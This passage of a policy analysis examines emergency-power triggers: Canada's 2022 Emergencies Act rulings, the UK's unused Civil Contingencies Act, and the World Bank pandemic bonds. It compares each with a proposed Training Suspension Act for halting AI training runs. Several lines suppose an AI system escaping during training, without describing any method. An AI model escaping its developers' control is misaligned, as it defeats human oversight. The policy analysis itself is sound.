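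The scheme works worst if Congress can't meet. Suppose an attack leaves 100 representatives dead or unable to travel. If extending the powers takes 80 percent of the whole House, the remaining 335 members could never reach the required 348 votes, and the powers would lapse during the disaster. If it takes 80 percent of those present, 268 votes would be enough, but anyone who kept opponents away would make an extension easier. If the House lacked a quorum before the first vote, the president would keep acting alone until it had one. Remote voting would help members who can't travel, but the Constitution requires an election to fill a vacant House seat, and an election takes weeks at best.

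## Canada's Emergencies Act in 2022: disagreement over whether the condition was met

Canada's cabinet, like the US president, declares emergencies and uses the powers that follow. But Canadian law lets it declare one only if the situation fits a detailed definition, and judges can rule on whether it did. In February 2022, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency over protests against COVID-19 rules. A public inquiry found that the government had met the legal test. Two courts have since disagreed, and the Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to hear the case.

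### A borrowed definition

The Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced the War Measures Act, under which a government proclamation was "conclusive evidence" of war, invasion or insurrection. That left judges with almost nothing to review when the government used the old law in 1970, after Quebec separatists kidnapped two men. The Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) describes how Parliament tried to prevent a repeat. The first draft of the new law let the cabinet declare an emergency if it was "of the opinion" that one existed. Parliament changed this to a belief "on reasonable grounds", and the minister in charge of the bill explained that this would let people challenge a declaration in court.

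To declare a public order emergency, the cabinet must have reasonable grounds to believe that:

- there are "threats to the security of Canada", a phrase the Act defines by reference to the law governing the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The relevant part covers activities that support the threat or use of "serious violence against persons or property" for a political, religious or ideological purpose;
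- an urgent and temporary situation seriously endangers Canadians' lives, health or safety;
- the situation exceeds "the capacity or authority of a province";
- no other law of Canada can deal with it effectively.

(A serious threat to the country's sovereignty, security and territorial integrity can replace the middle two conditions, but the government didn't claim that there was one.)

The borrowed definition has the advantage of being familiar to officials and judges, because Parliament had examined it at length shortly before borrowing it and nine other federal laws use it. But it was originally written to limit whom an intelligence agency may investigate. Justice Mosley, the Federal Court judge who first heard the 2022 case, had some sympathy with the view that it is a poor threshold for emergency powers, since there may be other good reasons to declare an emergency.

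The Act also requires the cabinet to consult the affected provinces. If only one province is affected, the cabinet can't declare an emergency unless that province says it can't cope. Ministers must explain the declaration to both houses of Parliament in writing within seven sitting days and ask them to confirm it. The declaration also has a time limit. A parliamentary committee reviews how officials use the powers, and a public inquiry follows. These checks are closer to those in the Training Suspension Act than anything in the US emergency laws is, but the Emergencies Act has no certifier separate from the cabinet.

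### Nine days in February

No government had used the Act before 2022, even against COVID-19 in 2020. The "Freedom Convoy" began as a protest against a rule that truckers had to be vaccinated to enter Canada. Hundreds of vehicles reached Ottawa on January 28 and blocked the city center. The organizers said they would stay until governments lifted every COVID-19 mandate. Other protesters blocked border crossings, including the Ambassador Bridge, the busiest crossing into the United States. On February 2, Ottawa's police chief said there might not be "a policing solution".

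Police cleared the Ambassador Bridge on February 13, and by February 14 traffic was moving again at two other crossings in Ontario. But about 500 vehicles were still in central Ottawa. At Coutts, on Alberta's border with Montana, police arrested 11 people and seized 14 firearms and a large supply of ammunition. Four of the 11 faced charges of conspiracy to commit murder.

The cabinet had left the decision to Trudeau, who consulted the provincial premiers that morning. Most of them thought the Act was unnecessary, and only Ontario, British Columbia and Newfoundland appear to have supported using it. CSIS had assessed that the protests did not meet its own statute's definition of a threat to the security of Canada, though its director ultimately agreed with using the Act. Brenda Lucki, head of the national police force, the RCMP, had written to the public safety minister's chief of staff that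 the police had not yet exhausted their existing powers. She later testified that she had been unable to present this view when ministers met on February 13.

In the last written advice to Trudeau, the head of the civil service recommended invoking the Act. She argued that the unrest fitted the definition of a security threat, but warned that this conclusion "may be vulnerable to challenge". She also promised to send a more detailed threat assessment separately, but nobody had written one.

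Trudeau's government declared the emergency that day and issued its orders on February 15. The orders banned public assemblies likely to breach the peace, for example by seriously disrupting trade, and made it an offense to travel to one or help fund it. Officials could require tow-truck operators to remove vehicles. Banks had to freeze the accounts of anyone involved and report them to the RCMP or CSIS, and neither step required a warrant. The RCMP gave banks information on about 57 people and organizations, and the banks froze about 257 accounts.

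Between February 17 and 21, police arrested 196 people in Ottawa and removed 115 vehicles. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration on February 21. The motion reached the Senate the next day, and the government revoked the declaration on February 23.

The House of Commons vote is better evidence of consent than Congress's funding of the war against the Islamic State, because members voted on this particular emergency while the government was using the powers. But a motion doesn't amend a statute, so if the protests fell outside the Act's definition of an emergency, the vote could show that the declaration had political support but not that it was lawful.

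### Where the inquiry and the courts differ

Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the inquiry, heard from Trudeau and eight other ministers and concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the threshold. Justice Mosley held in January 2024 that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's powers, and the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed in January 2026.

The parties to the court case largely agreed about what had happened but disagreed about how much danger it showed. The government saw the guns at Coutts as a sign that violence could break out elsewhere. The appeal judges accepted that Coutts was the one clear threat of serious violence, but the police had dealt with it under ordinary criminal law. The judges found the rest of the evidence vague. For instance, the government mentioned bomb threats to Vancouver hospitals in its explanation to Parliament, but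 admitted that nobody had established a link to the convoy.

Much more of the dispute was about what the Act's words mean. The government argued that "serious violence" meant anything beyond minor acts such as throwing tomatoes at politicians. Both courts required at least bodily harm, meaning an injury that is more than brief or trifling. The government also argued that blocking a bridge is as serious as damaging it, since nobody can use it either way. The appeal judges replied that this reading would let a government use emergency powers against any protest that blocks a pipeline or a railway. They also saw no reason to read the definition more loosely in the Emergencies Act than in the CSIS law, because emergency powers intrude further on people's rights than an intelligence investigation does.

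The courts seem right about this, but their reading has a drawback. Parliament chose a narrow trigger that excludes severe economic disruption, whether or not its members in 1988 had considered that trucks might block a bridge. Justice Mosley said he would have found a threat to security if Parliament had left that phrase undefined.

The requirement that no other law be adequate is harder to interpret. Canada had plenty of laws against blocking roads and intimidating people, but the police in Ottawa weren't enforcing them. The government said laws that had failed to end the blockade were not effective. The Federal Court of Appeal answered that Ottawa lacked police officers rather than laws, and the emergency orders didn't supply any officers. Ontario could have sent its provincial police or quickly appointed officers from other provinces.

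This answer is a little too simple, because a law that nobody can enforce is not much use, and the judges accepted that the emergency orders may have helped. Their stronger point was that the government never explained at the time why its ordinary powers wouldn't work. Its lawyers later suggested that the army lacked suitable equipment for towing trucks, but the judges refused to consider reasons that the cabinet had not given when it acted.

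The two courts partly disagreed about whether the federal government must wait for the provinces. Justice Mosley thought the Act appeared to make it wait while provinces decided whether they could cope. The appeal judges said that waiting indefinitely would be "manifestly irresponsible", and that provinces have no veto over an emergency that affects several of them. But they rejected the government's claim that an emergency qualifies as soon as it crosses a provincial border, and they faulted the cabinet for not engaging with the premiers who had said they could manage. In their view, the federal government also can't use an emergency to overrule a province that is able to act but chooses not to.

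The remaining disagreement was about deference, or how far judges should accept the government's view. Courts in the English legal tradition have usually shown "reflexive deference" to declarations of emergency, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026). The Canadian judges asked only whether the cabinet had reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat, not whether there really was one. They gave the cabinet wide discretion over whether to declare an emergency once the conditions held, but very little over what the conditions meant. According to Lawfare, both courts treated the definitions as binding constraints rather than flexible guidelines.

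Rouleau had observed that words such as "threat" and "serious" leave room for reasonable people to disagree. If so, a government that chooses one reasonable reading has arguably done nothing wrong. The appeal judges thought broad words did not turn an objective test into a matter of cabinet discretion. They added that Rouleau's job was to examine the circumstances of the declaration, not to decide whether it was lawful. He had acknowledged that his opinions did not bind the courts.

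### How much weight to give an expert's finding

The government objected that relying on the CSIS definition would in effect let CSIS decide whether the country had an emergency, though no one in the case argued that CSIS should have that power. The courts held that the cabinet could disagree with CSIS because ministers had other sources of information, but the appeal judges said the agency's assessment should have carried substantial weight. The cabinet could have asked for another assessment, and the head of the civil service did request one on February 14, but Trudeau invoked the Act before it was complete.

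This suggests a compromise between the independent certifier of the Training Suspension Act and a president who certifies his own emergencies. A minister could be allowed to depart from the expert body's finding if she explained in writing, before acting, what it had missed. That would guard against an expert who is too cautious or too narrowly focused. It would work only if the minister received the advice, and Lucki's email shows how easily a dissenting view can reach an aide but go no further. The Federal Court of Appeal wrote that Lucki had advised the cabinet, which is hard to reconcile with her testimony that she could not present her view to the ministers' meeting.

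### What a ruling is worth years later

The first court ruling came 23 months after the emergency ended, and the appeal ruling came almost four years after it ended. CP24's *Federal government appeals to Supreme Court on ruling over use of Emergencies* (2026) reported that the government then sought to appeal to the Supreme Court. The court's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) shows that it agreed on October 22, 2026, to hear the appeal. Deadlines for written arguments run until May 2027, so the final ruling will come more than five years after the nine-day emergency.

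A late ruling does little for people whose accounts the banks froze. They had no procedure for contesting the freeze while it lasted, and they got their money back long ago. Global News reported that a convoy spokesperson called the appeal ruling a "hollow victory", while the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which had brought one of the cases, valued its "guidance" for future governments. Justice Mosley had heard the case for a similar reason. He thought that if courts refused to rule once an emergency was over, a government could do the same thing again without knowing whether it was legal.

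Canada's courts ruled on whether the condition had been met. They let two civil liberties groups sue in the public interest, whereas US judges dismissed the Kosovo and Libya lawsuits for lack of standing. The Canadian case therefore did not depend on finding protesters with frozen accounts who were willing to spend years in court.

A faster hearing would not necessarily have been better. The first challenge in Canada came on February 17, so even the Training Suspension Act's seven-day deadline would have allowed a hearing as late as February 24, one day after the powers ended. The court might also have ruled the other way at an earlier hearing. Justice Mosley wrote that he began the case leaning toward the government, and that in the cabinet's place he might have agreed to invoke the Act. He credited the civil liberties groups' arguments with changing his thinking.

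He also had the memorandum to Trudeau, Lucki's email and the CSIS evidence, which reached him through the inquiry and which no court could have seen in the first week. The inquiry cleared the government but supplied much of the evidence that later counted against it, which is a good reason for a law to require both an inquiry and court review. The record still had gaps because the government had redacted the minutes of the final ministers' meeting.

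The Supreme Court could make such evidence harder to obtain. Formally, the governor general, the monarch's representative, declares an emergency on the cabinet's advice. The government argues that courts should therefore look only at what was before the governor general. The Federal Court of Appeal called it a "fiction" that she had exercised the powers separately from the cabinet, but the question is now before the Supreme Court. If the government wins on this point, judges may see little beyond the official orders and the explanation given to Parliament.

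Both courts held that the bank measures violated the right against unreasonable search and seizure. The order let banks pass customers' financial information to the RCMP and CSIS without a warrant and gave customers no way to object. A judge could have seen this by reading the order on the day the government issued it, without years of evidence. An emergency law could therefore provide for an urgent hearing on what an order does to people, at which a judge could suspend parts of it, and leave the question of whether there was an emergency for a fuller hearing later.

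Court review can also come too late to hold anyone to account. Trudeau had left office by the time of the appeal ruling. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, responded to the ruling by promising that a Conservative government would ensure that nobody could use the Act "to silence political opposition", according to meadowlakeNOW. Both courts said that Parliament could widen the definition if it wanted the Act to cover economic harm. Members voting on that change could draw on the example of an actual blockade and the record of how the government used the powers.

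## Emergency laws left unused in the COVID-19 pandemic

Like Canada, the United Kingdom had a general emergency law that it did not use against COVID-19. The law's limits were much like those in the Training Suspension Act. Ministers instead locked England down under an older law that gave Parliament far less control.

### The law Parliament had prepared

Fuel protests and floods in 2000 and an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001 persuaded the British government that its emergency laws, rooted in Cold War civil defense, were out of date. It consulted the public and published a draft bill, which a committee of both houses examined before Parliament passed the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. This process was calmer and more thorough than Congress's debate over the 2001 authorization of force, which took three days.

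According to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Parliamentary Scrutiny of the Government’s handling of Covid-19* (2020), the Act defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to security. The official notes to the Act give an epidemic as an example. Ministers can make emergency regulations if they pass a "triple lock":

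- an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur;
- the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it;
- the need for them is urgent.

Ministers also can't use the Act if existing legislation would do the job without a risk of serious delay.

The regulations can do almost anything that suits the purpose, including banning travel and amending other Acts of Parliament. They lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, so ministers must make them again to keep them in force. Parliament can amend or cancel them at any time. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *COVID-19 and the use and scrutiny of emergency powers* (2021) attributes these safeguards partly to the joint committee's work on the draft. No government had ever used the powers.

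### What ministers used instead

The Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 lets ministers in England make regulations against infectious disease. Parliament widened it in 2008, after the SARS outbreak. A minister who declares the matter urgent can bring regulations into force at once. Parliament then has 28 days to approve them but can't amend them, and the minister chooses how long they last.

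Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the first lockdown on March 23, 2020, and the regulations took effect on March 26. The government had introduced the bill for the Coronavirus Act 2020 on March 19, members first debated it on March 23, and it became law on March 25. The Act let retired doctors return to work and helped make possible the furlough scheme, under which the state paid idle workers' wages. It also gave ministers in Scotland and Northern Ireland powers equivalent to those in the 1984 Act, but it contained no new lockdown power for England.

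The House of Commons therefore voted on the English lockdown rules only after they had come into force.

| Lockdown rules for England, 2020 | In force | Approved by the Commons | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | March 26 | May 4 | 39 |
| First amendment | April 22 | May 4 | 12 |
| Second amendment | May 13 | June 15 | 33 |
| Third amendment | June 1 | June 15 | 14 |
| Fourth amendment | June 12 | Never | – |

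When members debated the third amendment, the fourth was already in force, and ministers replaced the fourth before anyone had voted on it. The first delay exceeded 28 days, probably because Parliament had gone into recess. ObiterJ (2020) points out in *Civil Contingencies Act* that if a house is adjourned when ministers make rules under the 1984 Act, its approval can wait until it returns. If ministers had made the same rules under the 2004 Act on March 26, both houses would have had to approve them by about April 2, and ministers would have had to make them again by about April 25.

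Tom Hickman, a barrister and law professor, observed that nobody seemed to know what would happen if a house of Parliament rejected rules that were already in force and had been amended. He concluded that accountability to Parliament was "more apparent than real". Members who doubted a rule had much the same reason to vote for it as members of Congress had for funding troops already in the field.

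The High Court and the Court of Appeal held that the lockdown was lawful. Claimants had argued that the 1984 Act didn't plainly authorize an order for a whole nation to stay at home, but the courts found that it contemplated a pandemic of this sort. It is less clear whether Parliament had meant to allow such an order. The House of Lords Constitution Committee noted that members had last considered these powers in 2008, when they might not have expected ministers to confine healthy people to their homes. Like most Swiss voters in 2013, members had approved wording that covered a lockdown without necessarily having one in mind.

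### An emergency they saw coming

Ministers mainly explained their choice by saying they had seen the pandemic coming. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the government's crisis committee, COBR, had been planning for an emergency bill since February 5 and agreed on February 26 that such a bill was the right way to handle the pandemic. COBR's minutes give the "basic principle" of the 2004 Act as "if you can foresee the emergency then you should take forward other legislation". Michael Gove, the minister for the Cabinet Office, told members of Parliament in April that the Act was for "an unexpected bolt from the blue".

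The Act doesn't require an emergency to come as a surprise. Reading it that way would exclude most epidemics, although the official notes give an epidemic as an example of an emergency. One of the people responsible for drafting the Act rejected this reading, and so did the legal experts whom the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee consulted.

Officials made a better version of the argument in a note for a COBR meeting on March 2. They doubted that regulations were urgently needed, because the peak was probably eight weeks away and Parliament could pass a bill by then. They cited guidance that ministers must prefer a bill if Parliament could pass one quickly. This is a good reason to have taken the Coronavirus Act's measures through Parliament, but it doesn't explain the lockdown, which ministers left out of the bill. They imposed that measure, the most drastic of all,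 without first asking Parliament, although they had rejected the 2004 Act on the ground that there was time to ask.

The strongest legal reason for not using the 2004 Act to order the lockdown is its rule about existing legislation. Two former Supreme Court justices, Baroness Hale and Lord Sumption, mentioned the rule as a possible obstacle, though both preferred the 2004 Act's safeguards. If the 1984 Act already allowed a lockdown, as the courts later held, ministers arguably couldn't use the 2004 Act to order one. The drafters wanted to make sweeping powers a last resort, but the rule leads ministers to use any older law that will serve, even one with much weaker safeguards. The Training Suspension Act could avoid this problem by applying its 30-day limit and court hearing to any order that halts a training run, whichever law the minister cites.

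### Scrutiny as a cost

Officials also saw the Act's safeguards as a reason not to use it. The March 2 note listed "substantial and repeated Parliamentary scrutiny" among the practical and political considerations, though its main argument for new legislation was that Parliament could examine the bill beforehand. Penny Mordaunt, the Paymaster General, told the Commons committee that the decision not to use the Act was legal rather than political, but her August 2020 letter to the committee had a different emphasis. She wrote that the Coronavirus Act gave "greater legal certainty" because emergency regulations would have needed approval within seven days and renewal every 30, Parliament could have amended them, and a court could have struck them down. The committee found it "troubling" that she gave the safeguards as a reason.

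Her letter is unusually direct evidence that a government saw the limits on one power as a reason to choose another. But she wrote it five months later to defend a choice already made, so it doesn't prove that the limits were the deciding reason.

The Coronavirus Act set looser limits. Most of its provisions would expire after two years, ministers had to report every two months, and the Commons voted every six months on whether to keep the temporary provisions. That vote was all or nothing, so a member who objected to one power could oppose it only by voting to end the others too, including those that helped hospitals find staff.

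The urgent procedure in the 1984 Act hardly limited ministers, because they only had to consider a rule urgent to use it. On May 11, 2020, the government advised people to wear face coverings, and five weeks later it still used the urgent procedure to make them compulsory on public transport. By the end of the parliamentary session in spring 2021, it had laid 425 sets of COVID-19 regulations before Parliament, only 25 of which needed approval beforehand.

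### Whether the Act suited a long emergency

Matt Hancock, the health secretary, told the Inquiry that the 2004 Act could be used for only 30 days and that a lockdown would probably last longer. That is misleading, because ministers can make the regulations again. But renewing everything monthly would have been a burden. A witness said in evidence published by the UK Parliament that monthly renewal would have been "untenable" for the powers that ministers took in the Coronavirus Act, and mentioned that furlough eventually funded 11 million jobs. An employer deciding whether to keep its staff needs to know that furlough will still exist next month.

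Another problem, raised by health minister Edward Argar, was that Parliament was about to go into recess and nobody knew when it could return. ObiterJ notes that neither the 2004 Act nor the 1984 Act provides for members being unable to meet. If illness had kept them away, regulations under the 2004 Act might have lapsed in the middle of a lockdown because Parliament couldn't vote on them. Ackerman's scheme, in which emergency powers lapse unless renewed by rising majorities, has the same weakness.

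The 2004 Act also lets the UK government make rules for the whole country without the consent of the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which normally run their own health policy. It only has to consult them. Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, argued that using the Act would have made the four governments less accountable to the people they serve. Johnson came to think a single approach would have been better. They disagreed partly about whether the UK Parliament's approval of the Act in 2004 was enough consent, given that Scottish voters had elected their own parliament to decide on health.

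These objections show that the country needed a new law for the long run, but not that the 2004 Act was unsuitable for the first month. Both parliamentary committees thought ministers could have used it as a stopgap while Parliament examined the Coronavirus Bill properly. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry did not decide whether that would have been better overall, but agreed that it would have allowed closer scrutiny of the bill. In a report published by the Bingham Centre, an independent commission rejected the view that the 2004 Act would generally suit public health emergencies. It accepted that any framework designed in advance might need new legislation when something unforeseen happened.

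The stopgap seems the better idea for the lockdown. Members would have had to debate confinement within a week, and the furlough scheme could have gone into ordinary legislation from the start. The rule about existing legislation might have prevented this, and Parliament would probably have to change it before ministers could rely on the Act as a stopgap.

### Nobody wanted to go first

Before Johnson chaired the March 2 meeting, the Cabinet Office advised him in a briefing that no government had yet used "these very extreme powers" and that using them now would "signal lack of grip". The legal note also predicted that people would see a first use as an overreaction or a failure to prepare, and warned of "unnecessary legal risk".

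These fears keep a law unused. No government had invoked the Act, so no court had ruled on what counts as an urgent need. Lawyers therefore advised caution, and the next government faced the same doubt. Practice exercises can teach officials how to use a law, but they can't produce a court ruling on what it means. Parliament could reduce the doubt by stating in the Act that a particular event, such as an epidemic spreading in the country faster than a stated rate, counts as an urgent need.

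After Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for an influenza pandemic, officials privately drafted another law, a pandemic flu bill, and they briefed Hancock on it on February 7, 2020. Clara Swinson, a senior health official, said this work made it possible to pass the Coronavirus Bill in time. But the government never consulted Parliament on the draft, and Parliament had three sitting days to consider powers that officials had years to think about.

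The Lords committee recommended that governments consult Parliament on such drafts in future. The UK government's *Government response to the Lords Constitution Committee’s report on COVID-19* promised only to "endeavour" to provide opportunities for this. Publishing a draft would take little effort, and members could have used those years to ask which law a lockdown would rest on. It would still fall well short of parliamentary consent, because members would not have voted on the draft.

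In March 2026, the UK government agreed to review the 2004 Act, including whether to adjust the safeguards on its emergency powers. It must lay the review before Parliament by March 2027. The Inquiry had also recommended that Parliament normally vote on sweeping public health rules before they take effect, and that urgent rules typically expire within two months. The government accepted the aim but wrote that the right procedure would be "a matter for the governments at that time". Ministers will therefore choose the procedure in a hurry, which a precommitment is supposed to prevent.

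### Spain, France and Canada

Spain used its existing emergency framework. Its constitution provides for three levels of emergency, called alarm, exception and siege. A 1981 law lists epidemics among the grounds for a state of alarm, the mildest level. The government can declare a state of alarm by itself for 15 days but needs the lower house of parliament to approve any extension. It needs the lower house's permission before it can declare a state of exception. In March 2020 the government declared a state of alarm and ordered people to stay at home, and the lower house approved its extensions.

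In July 2021, Spain's Constitutional Court held by six votes to five that the government had declared the wrong level of emergency. The majority reasoned that a general order to stay at home suspended freedom of movement rather than merely limiting it, and that a government can do this only under a state of exception. The ministers had chosen the level that the law assigned to epidemics, while the judges looked at how severe the measure was. In a mild epidemic, both approaches would have led to the same level. A drafter who wants several levels of emergency would do better to tie each level to what officials may do than to the cause of the danger, because officials know how severe an order is when they write it.

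France's general emergency law, made in 1955 during the Algerian war, covers public calamities as well as threats to public order. The government had used it after the 2015 terrorist attacks in Paris, but in March 2020 it began the lockdown under older health powers. Within a week, parliament had created a separate "state of health emergency", which the government could not extend beyond a month without a new law. This was quick and avoided using a law designed for policing. But parliament voted after the lockdown had started, so the new law was closer to ratification than to advance consent.

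Canada's federal Act also stayed unused, but this may mean that its conditions were working. The Act is meant for emergencies that the provinces can't handle. When Trudeau consulted the premiers about using it in April 2020, they opposed it, and the provinces managed under their own emergency laws.

### How common this was

Lex-Atlas: Covid-19's *Emergency Powers Dataset* (2023) classifies 47 jurisdictions by the kind of emergency they declared. Nineteen declared one under a statute, five under the constitution and nine under both. Fourteen declared none, including the United Kingdom, Sweden and China. Canada is among the 19, presumably because its provinces declared emergencies, so a country can count as having declared an emergency even though it left its main emergency law unused.

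Other counts differ widely. *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* reports that at least 125 national governments declared a state of emergency over COVID-19, compared with 137 countries that did so for any reason between 1985 and 2014. The legal scholars Tom Ginsburg and Mila Versteeg surveyed more than 100 countries in the first months of the pandemic and reported in a June 2020 draft that only 36 percent had declared a state of emergency, while 58 percent had relied on legislation. Timing may explain part of the gap, and definitions more of it. The Lex-Atlas figure falls from 70 percent to 30 percent if one counts only emergencies declared under a constitution.

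Ginsburg and Versteeg found that courts, legislatures and regional governments had often restrained the executive, contrary to the common view that nobody can do so in a crisis. Reliance on legislation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the British lockdown rested on legislation and Parliament didn't debate it for 39 days. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British public body that supports democracy abroad, warns against assuming that a government that uses only ordinary powers is unlikely to abuse them. It also points out that some governments had no choice but to use ordinary powers. Japan's 1947 constitution, for example, has no emergency provision, because of earlier abuses.

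In *This Time is Different* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt analyzed the first wave and concluded that many governments treated executive decrees as a substitute for a state of emergency. On that evidence, Britain's choice of the more convenient instrument was not unusual. Bjørnskov and Voigt also found that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media.

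In later work, *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) compared emergencies that broke the law with those that didn't. They found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that a stronger rule of law went with a higher risk of them. One possible reason is that democracies have more rules for a government to break. Whether a government broke the rules can also be a close call, as in Spain, where five of eleven judges thought it had not.

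But the same research found that more permissive emergency provisions were also associated with a higher risk. This is evidence against the idea that legislators can keep officials within the law by granting them broad powers, which they would have less need to exceed. The finding is only a correlation, and countries with permissive constitutions may differ in other ways.

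## The World Bank's pandemic bonds and the writing of numerical triggers

British ministers could leave the Civil Contingencies Act unused because invoking it was their choice. In 2017 the World Bank tried to remove that kind of discretion by selling bonds that would release money to fight an epidemic once published figures crossed set levels, whether or not any authority had declared an emergency.

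The Bank wanted to avoid a repeat of 2014, when donors were slow to fund the fight against Ebola in West Africa and more than 11,000 people died. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank’s Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn’t Function as Hoped* (2020) explains that investors lent the Bank $320 million at high interest, 6.9 percentage points above the benchmark rate on the safer bonds and 11.5 points above it on the riskier ones. If an epidemic met the bonds' conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, and the Bank would pass it on to poor countries. Reinsurance companies promised up to $105 million more through similar contracts called swaps. Donor governments paid the premiums and also paid into a separate "cash window", which a committee could spend on outbreaks that didn't meet the conditions.

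### What had to happen before the bonds paid

The prospectus ran to 386 pages and set different conditions for different diseases. According to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020), a coronavirus outbreak had to meet all of these:

- at least 250 cases, on a rolling count;
- at least 250 deaths in countries eligible to borrow from the Bank;
- at least 20 deaths in each of two or more countries;
- laboratory confirmation of more than 20 percent of cases;
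- exponential growth in the number of cases in eligible countries;
- at least 12 weeks since the outbreak began.

As certifier, the risk-modeling company AIR Worldwide applied the formulas to WHO figures and had no discretion over what counted as an emergency.

For Ebola, the threshold was also 250 deaths, according to Insurance Insider ILS's *Pandemic bond back on watch after 170 Ebola deaths*. At least 20 people had to die in each of two countries, and deaths had to be rising at a rate set by a formula. Investors asked whether bodies carried across a border would count.

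### Ebola in one country

An Ebola outbreak that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed almost 2,300 people, about nine times the threshold. But *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan, 2025) counts only four deaths in Uganda, after a family crossed the border for treatment. That was too few to meet the condition for a second country, so the bonds paid nothing. The committee gave $50 million from the cash window instead.

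Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked at the Bank for more than three decades, accused it of making the triggers late and complicated so that they would be less likely to release the money. Michael Bennett, the Bank's head of structured finance, replied that it had designed the bonds for epidemics that cross borders, as Strohecker reported for Reuters in 2019. Madhav and colleagues largely side with the Bank on this point. They think the trigger correctly reflected the decision to cover only multi-country epidemics, so critics should have attacked that decision instead.

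Bennett was right about the terms, and investors had agreed to lose money only under those terms. The Bank couldn't appeal to the purpose of the bonds, as a minister might with a statute. But in its promotional video, the Bank had claimed that the program could have saved thousands of lives in 2014. In a 2017 speech, its president, Jim Yong Kim, said that when Ebola came back, money would "go right out" with the first case. He may have been thinking of the cash window, but someone who heard him would hardly have expected a condition of 20 deaths in a second country.

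### COVID-19 and the growth condition

The bonds covered COVID-19, which was unknown when the Bank sold them, because the Bank had listed coronaviruses as a family.

The outbreak officially began on December 31, 2019, so the 12 weeks ended on March 24, 2020, 13 days after the WHO had called it a pandemic. The growth condition then delayed the payment. AIR Worldwide needed two weeks of data to calculate growth, and the first period that qualified ran from March 31 to April 13. Its report confirming that COVID-19 had met every condition was dated April 16, by which time the disease had killed almost 150,000 people.

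The payout was $195.84 million. Artemis, a news site about catastrophe bonds, reports that investors and reinsurers lost all $150 million of the riskier class but only 16.67 percent of the $275 million in the safer class, the maximum for a coronavirus. The reinsurers' share reached the World Bank on April 24, and the bond money was due on May 15, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Pandemic Insurance for Poor Countries Pays Out $195.8 Million* (2020). A committee divided the total among 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each, and the Bank finished transferring the money on September 30.

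The Bank argued that this was early for the countries concerned. It said the world's poorest countries had 4,653 reported cases, or 0.62 percent of the global total, when COVID-19 met the conditions. Those figures imply about 750,000 cases worldwide, a total reached around March 31, more than two weeks before AIR's report. The World Bank's *PEF Allocates US$195 Million to More than 60 Low-Income Countries* (2020) gives 35,195 cases in the poorest countries by April 24, over seven times as many. Poor countries also tested few people, so their outbreaks were probably larger than reported.

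### Whether the insurance was worth buying

Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the bonds "a dumb idea" in a private email and compared them to insuring his toaster, meaning that the sums were too small for the Bank to need insurance. The Bank planned to spend $160 billion on COVID-19 over 15 months, more than 800 times what the bonds and swaps paid. Jonas added that a government or bank that can borrow cheaply shouldn't buy insurance. In a 2019 *Nature* article, Jonas argued for spending on surveillance and diagnosis instead, citing World Bank estimates that poor countries' investments in core public health systems return 25 to 88 percent a year.

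Kim answered that public money had not been reliable in emergencies, and that the program had raised as much as it could. An executive at Munich Re, one of the reinsurers, said high premiums were reasonable for a new kind of risk. Countries received more than the $107.2 million donors paid in premiums, but this is weak evidence of a good price because a pandemic happened to occur within the three-year term. For donors to break even at that price, payouts would have to average about a quarter of the $425 million in cover every three years.

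The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The future of pandemic financing* makes a more useful criticism, that the Bank never made clear whether it mainly wanted to get money to countries quickly and cheaply or to create a market in pandemic risk. It could have created the market while overpaying to get money to countries. A drafter who hasn't ranked a law's aims can't say which mistakes its trigger should avoid.

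The Bank did not renew the bonds when they matured in July 2020.

### False alarms and misses

A trigger can lead officials to act when there is no emergency, or keep them from acting when there is one. Suppose a needless action costs F, a missed emergency costs M, and p is the probability that the emergency is real. Acting wastes F with probability 1 − p, and waiting costs M with probability p. Acting is therefore better on average when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, which is the same as saying that

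p > F / (F + M).

If a needless halt to a training run does 1 unit of harm and a missed escape does 99, the minister should halt the run whenever the chance of an escape exceeds 1 percent. About 99 in 100 halts ordered near that threshold would turn out to be needless, but each would still have been a sensible decision.

The Training Suspension Act doesn't specify how sure the director must be before he certifies an escape. If he certifies only when he thinks an escape is more likely than not, he is treating a needless halt and a missed escape as equally bad. Few members of parliament would agree with that, so they should set the standard of proof themselves.

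The formula does not account for who is harmed by each kind of error. Under the bonds, investors would have lost money on a false alarm, while people in the Congo suffered when the trigger missed a real emergency. Investors could refuse to buy if they disliked the terms, but the people at risk of Ebola had no comparable power. Madhav and colleagues describe the conditions as the result of a tug-of-war between recipients, who want money early on little evidence, and investors, who want indisputable proof. Developers who help write an AI law would be in the investors' position, since they lose money when the government halts a training run needlessly.

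Each further false alarm also does more harm, because the public might stop believing the certifier after several needless halts. A threshold of 1 percent might therefore be too low for an expensive measure, even if the formula gives that figure for a single decision.

### Adding conditions

Drafters often add conditions to prevent false alarms, but each one makes the trigger more likely to miss a real emergency. If three independent conditions are each met in 80 percent of real emergencies, all three are met in only 51 percent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Suppose each is also met in 10 percent of harmless cases that look alarming. A drafter could then choose among three rules.

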